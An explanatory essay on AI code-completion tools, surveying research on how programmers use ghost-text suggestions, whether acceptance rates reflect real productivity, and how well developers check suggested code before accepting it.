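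One student accepted many suggestions, including some that would not have helped, yet said, "It kind of feels like it's generating what I'm thinking," and added that this didn't feel right. This is a problem for Liu's test, because programmers can have that feeling when their thoughts have been following the suggestions. An experienced programmer like Liu is probably better at telling the difference, but the feeling alone doesn't prove that the programmer thought of the line before seeing it suggested.

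### What later studies add

All three studies used Copilot as it was in 2022, when it had no chat assistant and could not propose changes to existing code. Later work supports parts of their account. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues studied Amazon's completion tool with two groups of ten students. They recorded the first group's screens and used the recordings to design a plugin that logged the second group's keystrokes and edits in six Python tasks.

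The behaviours they listed from the first group include typing out code similar to a suggestion by hand, so the slow accept is not limited to Copilot or to one class. Like Barke's participants, the students also wrote comments as commands to the tool, with verbs such as "create" and "write", and often removed them later.

The clearest pattern in the logs is how often students accepted the end of a line and then trimmed it. Completions of lines students had already started made up 20% of logged actions in the easiest pair of tasks and 27% in the hardest, while suggestions accepted on an empty line fell from 7% to 4%. Runs of backspacing made up between 23% and 29%. One student accepted a whole comment about printing "your favorite color", deleted most of it, and used the opening words to start a different comment.

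Liu would have rejected that comment because it was not what the student had in mind. But the tool still served as an ordinary typing aid, since the student knew which words to keep and didn't have to type them. An inexact match doesn't show that the programmer relied on the tool to decide what to write. Cases where the programmer keeps text they had not planned are better evidence of that.

Students kept a larger share of the suggested code as the study went on. Of the suggested lines they inserted, 39% were still in the finished file in the first pair of tasks, 58% in the second and 65% in the third. Javahar and colleagues suggest that students may have grown more familiar with the tool and trusted it more, or that harder tasks encouraged them to rely on it. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't separate these explanations. The plugin also had to infer which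 text came from CodeWhisperer, partly from sudden insertions of more than three characters, and it recorded nothing for some students in some tasks.

Professionals who have both ghost text and chat use them differently. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, studied 22 employees at the software company SAP. The participants completed 12 short tasks, including coding, debugging and writing tests, over two sessions, and the researchers labelled about 66 hours of screen recordings. With ghost text, developers worked by trial and error, generating and discarding many suggestions. Chat took more thought at the start because they had to describe what they wanted.

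Programmers can use ghost text to explore as well as to accelerate, so exploration isn't limited to chat. Unlike Axel, someone who requests several versions in the editor and keeps the one that works is exploring, even if each version appears in grey at the cursor. The form of the tool therefore doesn't determine whether a suggestion is a typing aid.

Developers who used only one of the two methods finished tasks faster than those without Copilot, while using both in the same task brought no significant gain. Participants chose how to use Copilot, and the researchers compared those choices afterwards, so switching may not be the cause. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report that developers mostly switched when the first method had given poor results, which means harder tasks would tend to end up in the group that used both.

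Between the sessions, the same developers kept a diary of their ordinary work. About 27% of the 445 tasks they recorded involved AI, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it for at least an hour a day. They rated the tasks involving AI as more mentally demanding than the others but felt more productive during them.

The attention programmers give to AI assistance also depends on the kind of task. *How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025), a summary published by the software development research programme DORA, describes an eye-tracking study of student developers. The students did two short tasks, one using an unfamiliar library and one working out what a cryptic function did. They gave nearly 19% of their visual attention to the AI chat during mechanical work, such as installing packages and writing standard code, but less than 1% when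 they had to interpret code. They often ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time, because they wanted to stay in control and understand the code themselves.

That agrees with Barke and colleagues' finding that people turn to the tool for unfamiliar libraries, but it adds that programmers don't always turn to the AI when they don't know something. Some prefer to work alone when the task is to understand code. The DORA summary doesn't give the number of students, and its figures cover attention to chat, not to ghost text.

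### How many programmers still use completion?

Most professional developers now use agents. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. In April, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers alone, the figure was 40%. Rapid growth between April and July may explain some of the difference between the two surveys, which also reached different people.

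Developers who use agents still write some code themselves. In the same JetBrains survey, as JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports, developers estimated that agents had written 47% of their code in the previous month. They had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% without any. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The averages also hide three quite different groups:

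| Group | Share of developers | Code written by agents | Written with some AI help | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The middle category, code written with some AI help, could include both completion and chat, so the survey doesn't measure completion separately. The most direct comparison is still Cursor's two-to-one ratio of agent users to Tab users, which InfoQ reported. Cursor founders Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that they made the same shift within a year, from editing files by hand to working with agents that write most of their code.

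In the Cursor forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, the company replied that most users use both Tab and agents. But if twice as many people use agents as use Tab, at most half of all users can use both, so the two statements can't both be true if use is measured the same way in each. They may cover different periods.

The reply also says that agents suit bigger tasks, while Tab remains essential for careful local edits and quick changes. If programmers do divide their work this way, much of the exploration that Barke and colleagues saw in 2022 has moved from code completion to agents. The comparison with a typing aid would then fit Tab better than it fitted the early Copilot, but would apply to a smaller share of the code.

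## What does accepting a suggestion say about its value?

Makers of completion tools tune them to how often developers accept suggestions, and companies that buy the tools often judge them by the same measure. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with more than 400 developers at a business-data company. They accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines of code, and the satisfaction score was 72%. If both rates cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rest.

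The acceptance rate is popular partly because it is easy to measure. An editor already records how many suggestions it shows and how often the programmer presses Tab. GitHub had to ask its users about their productivity to find out whether the rate was related to it.

### A survey of Copilot's first users

For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free Copilot preview in early 2022. They matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of the respondents' usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other statements covered frustration, learning and job satisfaction. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one productivity score and checked which usage measures were associated with a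 high score.

| Measure | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions ÷ shown | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ shown | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour of use | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate ranked first among the measures compared, and GitHub's *Research* (2022) publicised its link to how productive users felt as the strongest the company had found. The correlation is still weak at 0.24, which means the two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared). With this many users the link is very unlikely to be chance, but one person's acceptance rate is a poor guide to how productive that person feels.

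Ziegler and colleagues had expected lasting suggestions to matter more, since a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time reading and removing it. They explain the surprise by saying that "coding is not typing". A rough suggestion that the programmer reworks may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. If that is right, many users valued Copilot for something other than help with typing.

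The table only loosely supports this. The top four measures differ little, and two of them count text that lasted. The correlation disappears only for the share of *accepted* suggestions that survive, which doesn't reflect how much the tool contributed. Someone who accepts two suggestions in a month and keeps both scores 100% but has little reason to feel more productive.

The survey also can't establish causation. About 12% of the people who got the email ended up in the matched data, and all of them had chosen to try an early version of the tool. Someone enthusiastic about Copilot might both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. A programmer who feels less frustrated has benefited, but may not have finished sooner. Ziegler and colleagues cite a trial in which people liked Copilot but did not complete tasks measurably faster than with IntelliCode.

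### Two programmers with the same rate

In a made-up example, Nina and Omar each see 200 suggestions in a day and accept 60. Each suggestion takes 2 seconds to read, and one that stays in the code saves 8 seconds of typing. Nina keeps nearly everything she accepts, while Omar soon deletes or rewrites half.

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted characters (50 per suggestion) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
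| Suggestions kept | 57 | 30 |
| Retained characters | 2,850 | 1,500 |
| Typing saved | 456 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Reading time, all 200 suggestions | 400 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Net result | 56 seconds gained | 160 seconds lost |

Omar's loss doesn't yet include the time he spends on repairs. By acceptance rate, the two get the same value from the tool.

Measuring retention separates accepted code that users keep from code they soon revert. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* defines Microsoft's measure, "accepted and retained characters", as the average number of characters per user that the user accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. Microsoft caps each user's total at 35,000 characters so that a few very heavy users can't dominate the average.

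In the 2022 survey data, the average user had left 64% of accepted suggestions completely unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. If small edits don't count as changes, those figures rise to 86% and 76%. So programmers often edited the suggestions they accepted, but the edits were mostly small.

Retention can still understate or overstate a suggestion's value. Omar may be keeping the structure of a suggestion and replacing its details, as Ziegler and colleagues describe, in which case the text he deleted helped him. Nina may keep every suggestion because she doesn't check them. If she accepts `return sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)` in the shop program and runs it an hour later with items in the cart, the line counts as retained after 30 seconds and after five minutes, even though it crashes on an empty cart.

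Microsoft found a fault of this kind while developing its unified model. The model wrote the correct text but put it at least one line away from where it belonged, for instance adding a password field to a form before the email field instead of after it. Staff noticed this when they used the model themselves, but the company's benchmarks and online experiments did not detect it. The Copilot report concludes that no single metric can show that a model is acceptable.

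### From accepted text to finished work

A better test is to give completion to some programmers and not others, then compare how much work they finish. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three such experiments from 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was mainly a completion tool. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each chose at random which developers or teams got access first. The combined sample had 4,867 people.

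Many developers with access didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore understate the tool's effect on its users, so the researchers scaled the difference up. For example, if an offer raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on the developers it persuaded to use the tool is about 25%.

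By this method, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Commits rose by 14%, but that increase could be due to chance. The estimated increase in pull requests was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Another experiment at Accenture ended when a layoff affected 42% of its participants. Including a rough estimate from it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

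Developers also built their code, or turned it into a runnable program, 38% more often. They may have been doing more work, or accepting suggestions and then building the program to check them for errors. At Accenture, builds rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which looks like trial and error. Microsoft's developers showed no significant fall in successful builds, and reviewers there approved their pull requests about 10% more often. Cui and colleagues found no sign that quality fell at Microsoft, but they call their quality estimates noisy.

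These results are better evidence of value than any acceptance rate, because colleagues review a pull request before it becomes part of the product. The results still count units of work whose size can change, though Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable.

### More code, few more releases

Tracking whether extra code becomes software that people can use is harder inside one company. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's records of who used which tool. The paper also covers agents, which had larger effects than completion. For code completion alone, it follows about 14,000 people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool.

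These developers were not randomly assigned to Copilot, and people tend to sign up for a tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each subscriber with a developer who never adopted Copilot but had a similar record of commits over the previous weeks. Both had to have made a pull request around the matching date. The partner's data came from exactly one year earlier, because a non-subscriber in 2022 might have been using AI privately. The researchers then compared how each person's weekly output changed from its earlier average. Their preferred figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the novelty should have worn off.

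| Weekly output | Measured change | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

A release is a packaged version of the software with its own version number. The effect shrinks at every step from typing code to releasing it, except for a small rise between pull requests and projects.

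Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Completion speeds up the writing of lines, but people still have to fit the lines into a working whole, review the changes and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

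(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 reflects how much each stage depends on the output of the previous one. The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low and means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, for which the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files. Applying the formula to 1.54 gives 1.30 for commits, and the rest of the third column is calculated the same way. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

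The match with the data is close partly because the researchers chose the two parameters to fit these same figures. The match shows that bottlenecks could produce the pattern, but other causes could too.

The suggestions may have made the code longer without making the software do more. Demirer and colleagues accept that agents may pad their code, but argue that this concern does not apply to completion because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They also assume in their model that with completion "the developer still writes every line". This assumption treats completion as a typing aid, which is accurate for a programmer like Liu, who accepts only lines already in mind. But if a programmer who would have written eight lines accepts a twenty-line block that does the same job, the code grows by twelve lines with no added functionality.

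The 228% is also an average of individual percentages. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they made only 11% more commits. In the study, commits rose by 85% among the least active quarter of Copilot subscribers and by 21% among the most active. The total amount of code may therefore have grown by less than 228%.

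Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI to check that they weren't just measuring busy periods. Commits were 14% higher after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, which they interpreted as no lasting effect. Commits were 23% higher after people adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that may itself help developers. Both increases are small compared with the effects of agents, but not compared with the 36% for completion, some of which may come from when people choose to adopt new tools.

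The company experiments avoid that problem, and they don't show the same decline from stage to stage. Cui and colleagues estimated a larger rise for pull requests than for commits, but their estimates are too imprecise to contradict or confirm the pattern in the GitHub study.

The GitHub data also cover only public projects and contain almost no information about code quality. The result for releases is based on only 3,522 subscribers, because most developers had made no release in the weeks before they adopted Copilot. The plausible range for this result is about 2% to 18%.

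### When the feeling is wrong

Ziegler and colleagues tested acceptance rate against how productive people felt, so its value as a measure depends on how well people can judge their own productivity. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests they can get it badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks first, they couldn't inflate the count when using AI by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

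The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

When developers in the trial could use AI, most worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor offers a chat assistant and an agent as well as Tab completion. On tasks without AI, developers could still use older kinds of completion, but not completion that used a language model. The trial was therefore not mainly about completion, and its result can't show whether ghost text alone slows anyone down. The developers also knew their large projects unusually well, so they perhaps had less to gain from help.

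METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took part, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change.

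METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Time was also harder to record, since people often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason to distrust any measure that has been checked only against developers' perceptions.

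### What the rate can fairly measure

Acceptance rate is most useful when nearly everything else stays the same. If a company gives a random half of its users a new version of the model, keeping the editor and the kind of suggestion the same, and that half accepts noticeably fewer suggestions than the other, the new version probably predicts users' intentions less well. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate for small comparisons like this and for coarse monitoring.

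Acceptance rate is a poor measure when the form of the suggestions changes. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. If programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they now accept 60 out of 130. The rate rises from 30% to 46% even though the code is the same. This problem also arises when comparing ghost text with next edit suggestions, or one company's tool with another's.

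Acceptance rate is also a poor way to compare developers. In the 2022 data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mainly because different people were coding at those times. Jiang and colleagues could predict acceptance largely from a developer's past behaviour. At Microsoft, developers who had been less productive before the experiment accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.2% for the others. They may have had more to gain from the help or been less critical of it, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. A manager who ranked staff by acceptance rate would tend to put the less productive half slightly ahead, along with anyone who often accepted suggestions by accident.

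A company that wants to know whether code completion is worth its price would learn more from an experiment like Microsoft's, with randomly assigned access and a preselected measure of finished work. It may not have long to run one. Microsoft had to end its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and wanted access.

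## Do programmers check suggestions before they accept them?

You can't tell from a log of accepted suggestions whether anyone read them. Suppose the editor proposes `return self.prices.mean()` in the shop program, where `prices` is a list. To stop this mistake, the programmer needs a chance to reject the line, has to pay attention to it, and needs enough skill to know that Python lists have no `mean` method. Ghost text always provides the chance, but attention and skill depend on the programmer. A tired expert may accept the line without reading it closely, and a diligent beginner may study it for a minute and still miss the mistake.

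A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the other. Making people wait before they accept a suggestion might help the tired expert but not the beginner, who has already waited.

### Why a mostly right tool discourages checking

People tend to follow automated advice even when they have information that contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts, and says it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. A programmer who accepted `mean()` would be making an error of commission, while overlooking the division by zero because the editor hasn't underlined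 anything would be an error of omission.

People have little reason to check a tool that is usually right. Suppose again that one accepted suggestion in a hundred contains a bug that takes ten minutes to fix, and that reading a suggestion takes 2 seconds. Reading all hundred takes 200 seconds, which saves time overall if the programmer has more than a one-in-three chance of catching the bug. But 99 times out of 100 the programmer finds nothing, while a missed bug causes trouble only later and may be left for someone else to fix. If the tool improves until only one suggestion in a thousand has such a bug, reading them all takes 2,000 seconds to save at most 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the bug does harm beyond the time it takes to fix.

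People also check less when a correction means more work. The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Ghost text is unusually easy to dismiss, since the programmer only has to keep typing, but the programmer then still has to write the line.

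People don't always show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first gave their own answer to an identification task and then saw advice that contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

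Programmers are experts with a stake in the result, and they don't accept most suggestions, so they might be fairly resistant to accepting wrong ones. Researchers have to test this by looking at what programmers do when a suggestion is wrong.

### The Clover experiment

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted misleading suggestions among ordinary ones and recorded which students accepted them. They built Clover, a VS Code extension that uses Google's Gemini 3 model to suggest one line at a time. The misleading suggestions, called "attention checks", conflicted with what the student was trying to do. For example, a student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might get `count--`, which subtracts one.

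The participants were students in a second programming course at Temple University, which normally prohibits generative AI. They had 60 minutes to solve the rainfall problem, a classic exercise about averaging rainfall readings, in Java. Nobody told them about the planted suggestions, a deception the university's ethics board had approved. The researchers analyzed data from 55 students, after removing one with an extremely long average dwell time.

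A student failed a check by accepting the planted line with Tab, or typing it out in full, and then leaving it alone. Clover counted an immediate edit or deletion as a rejection, but a student who accepted the line and checked it a few minutes later still failed. The rule on immediate edits matters because students often made them. On average, they ignored 36 suggestions, accepted 17 with Tab and left them unchanged, and accepted another 18 but edited them at once.

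The researchers then compared how students ranked on different measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the students in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab acceptance rate and share of checks failed | 0.73 |
| Average dwell time and share of checks failed | −0.26 |
| Tab acceptance rate and average dwell time | −0.47 |
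| Tab acceptance rate and tests passed | −0.10 |
| Share of checks failed and tests passed | −0.17 |

With 55 students, a correlation needs to be about 0.27 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The link between Tab acceptance and failed checks passes easily, but the one between longer dwell time and fewer failures falls just short.

Neither accepting more suggestions nor failing more checks predicted success at the task, but the task was a crude measure of success. Twenty-two students passed all 26 tests, and the average was 10.4. Those 22 perfect scores alone produce that average, so the other 33 students must have passed almost none. The scores therefore can't distinguish a nearly correct program from an empty one. Students could also run the tests as they worked, so they had a chance to notice and fix a planted error.

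### How much of the 0.73 is inattention?

If no student read any suggestions and each pressed Tab on a fixed share of them, a student who accepted 10% of suggestions would fail about 10% of the checks, and one who accepted 80% would fail about 80%. The correlation between acceptance rate and failure rate would be close to 1, even though all the students were equally inattentive. Clover's Tab acceptance rate also counts the planted suggestions, so each time a student fails a check by pressing Tab, both rates rise.

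At the other extreme, a student who never looks at the grey text will pass every check. Ten students in the experiment never left a suggestion unchanged after accepting it with Tab. They could fail a check only by typing out the planted line, so they were almost certain to rank low on both measures.

Three made-up students show what the correlation can't distinguish. Each sees 50 good suggestions and 10 planted ones.

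| | Good accepted | Planted accepted | Overall acceptance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 68% | 70 points |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Ben and Chloe fail equally few checks, but only Ben distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones. Ana and Chloe accept suggestions at very different rates, though neither distinguishes good from bad. The last column is the better measure of oversight because it compares each person's responses to good and bad suggestions. Clover's logs label the planted suggestions, so the researchers could make this comparison with their existing data after checking which of the ordinary suggestions were good.

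That still wouldn't separate lack of attention from lack of skill. An experimenter could show students the planted lines again afterwards and ask what was wrong with them. Students who could then explain the mistake probably hadn't looked properly the first time, while the others may have looked but not understood. `count--` is a good test of attention because almost everyone in a second programming course knows what it does.

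Dwell time seems like a more direct measure of attention, but the evidence for it is weaker than the −0.26 suggests. Students with longer dwell times also pressed Tab less, which by itself leads to fewer failures. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third measure gives

(−0.26 − 0.73 × (−0.47)) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.14

Among students with similar Tab acceptance rates, those who waited longer did not fail fewer checks. Adjusting for the Tab rate may remove a little too much, since that rate includes some of the failures. The average dwell time was 12.2 seconds, far longer than it takes to read a single line. Students may have spent much of that time rereading the assignment or thinking about something else.

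Eye tracking could help researchers distinguish code that a programmer read from code that was only on the screen. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. However, a person can look straight at a mistake and miss it.

The 0.73 is still useful to an instructor who can look closely at only a few students' code. The students who pressed Tab most also accepted the largest share of misleading lines, whatever the reason, so their code is a good place to start.

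### What programmers report and what they do

Most professionals say they check AI-generated code. In a survey of practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that 89.8% said they always or often verified it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that, of 621 people in quantum computing who answered a question about verification, 79% said they reviewed code by hand, 60% used automated tests or verification, and 5% did no checking.

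In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

These figures don't necessarily conflict. A programmer who runs the code and looks at the output has verified it in some sense without reading it. In Latif's survey, running the code was the most common method, used by 73%, while 27% used unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. But running the code can miss bugs. The shop program, for instance, wouldn't crash if the programmer ran it with items in the cart.

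Latif and colleagues also watched 14 other developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Three read every generated file before running anything. Two judged the result mainly by what appeared on the screen and didn't read the code, and one of those two later couldn't find a small bug in it. These 14 developers hadn't answered the survey, so the study can't show whether individuals check less than they say they do. The agents also wrote whole files, and people may read a single line of ghost text more carefully.

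Experience seems to matter, but only from about eight years on. In the survey, 10% to 13% of developers in each group with up to seven years' experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Careful readers also reported accepting fewer suggestions that later turned out to have bugs. Latif and colleagues note that the same people supplied both answers, so the pattern might reflect general conscientiousness or a wish to appear conscientious.

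Even an experienced developer can skip the check when a suggestion sounds confident. One respondent merged a change after a quick skim because the model had included a tidy summary of the unusual cases the code supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Another developer, in the observed sessions, accepted output he doubted because he had already paid for it and didn't want to waste the money. Because he didn't trust the code, his decision wasn't an example of automation bias.

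*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept suggestions when a task felt either very familiar or very unfamiliar. This is probably because they can quickly recognise a good line on familiar tasks and don't know enough to object on unfamiliar ones.

Surveys also ask about trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trusted AI output at work:

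| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Programmers can find a suggestion easy to verify and still not verify it, so the most popular answer may not describe good oversight, even though it sounds like it does. The safer a suggestion looks, the easier it is to put off checking it.

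Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and compares this with 31% the year before. But the earlier survey asked people whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Someone who trusts only what they can verify might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and now counts towards the 87%. The respondents also aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

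### Approving work beyond one's own skill

A programmer who intends to check every suggestion still has to be able to judge it. In August 2026 Microsoft asked a random sample of its developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 331 of the answers and found that 24.2% described work beyond the developer's own skill, knowledge or capacity. One developer reported setting up deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put software into use, "which I did not have the skills to do before".

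The category also includes people who use AI to write clearer English or manage more projects at once, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of Microsoft's developers approve code they can't judge. The question invited examples of new abilities, and fewer than one in ten of the 4,000 invited developers responded. The largest group of answers, 45%, described familiar work that AI had made faster.

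Choudhuri and colleagues explain why checking might get worse, though the survey didn't measure it. A human expert who helps with a task usually has both the skill to do it and the judgment to tell whether the result is right. They argue that AI can supply the skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judgment to the developer. Taking the time to understand a solution helps the developer judge the next one, but a developer who keeps approving work without understanding it becomes a "hollow orchestrator", the paper's term for someone who keeps the role but can no longer follow the work.

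One participant said that knowing the field helped them keep the AI's fabrications out of their work, and worried about missing more as that knowledge became outdated. An interviewee in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* already lacked the knowledge needed on one project. This developer used AI to build something with unfamiliar technology and could check how it behaved, but not its code.

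How common this is depends on what people use the tools for. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know, which suggests that most can still check at least some of it. Completion tools probably create less of this problem than agents do, because they seldom produce a whole pipeline at once. But Emily had a small version of it when she accepted a line for drawing a chart with a library she had never used.

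### Attempts to improve checking

The simplest idea is to make suggestions short enough for programmers to read at a glance. Clover limited its suggestions to single lines for this reason, and students still accepted planted mistakes. The experiment had no group that received longer suggestions, so it can't show whether short ones helped. Short suggestions also have a drawback. A programmer who wants a whole function has to accept it in pieces and may judge the early lines before seeing what the later ones do. Microsoft has instead moved toward longer suggestions with Copilot's unified model.

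Another approach marks the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 employees of a large American technology company, about half of whom had never used AI code completion. Each employee worked on three small Python tasks, with up to ten minutes per task, starting from a flawed suggestion by OpenAI's Codex model. One version of the tool had no highlights, and another highlighted tokens (words or parts of words) to which Codex had given a low probability.

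For the third version, the researchers had first asked other programmers to correct the same suggestions. Six people worked on each one, and the tool highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

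Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no measurable benefit. A model may give a low probability to a good variable name because many other names would also be good. It may also give a high probability to wrong code. In the shop program, it would probably rate dividing by `len(self.prices)` as likely, because most people compute an average that way.

People finished significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens that other programmers had changed than when they marked low-probability tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The highlights did affect what people edited, since people left 35% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting.

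Highlights may create their own automation bias. In one task, deleting a single highlighted zero made the program pass all the supplied tests, but it would still fail in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with that highlight made this mistake, compared with two of the 11 with no highlights. The three submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5. The numbers are far too small to settle the matter, but they are consistent with an error of omission, in which the programmer fixes the marked spot and doesn't search elsewhere.

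The more useful version is also hard to build. The researchers knew which tokens six people had changed in the same suggestion, but an editor has no such data for a line it has just generated. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a model on the edits programmers make to suggestions in everyday use. This model would learn to mark mistakes that people often notice, but it might miss the ones they usually overlook.

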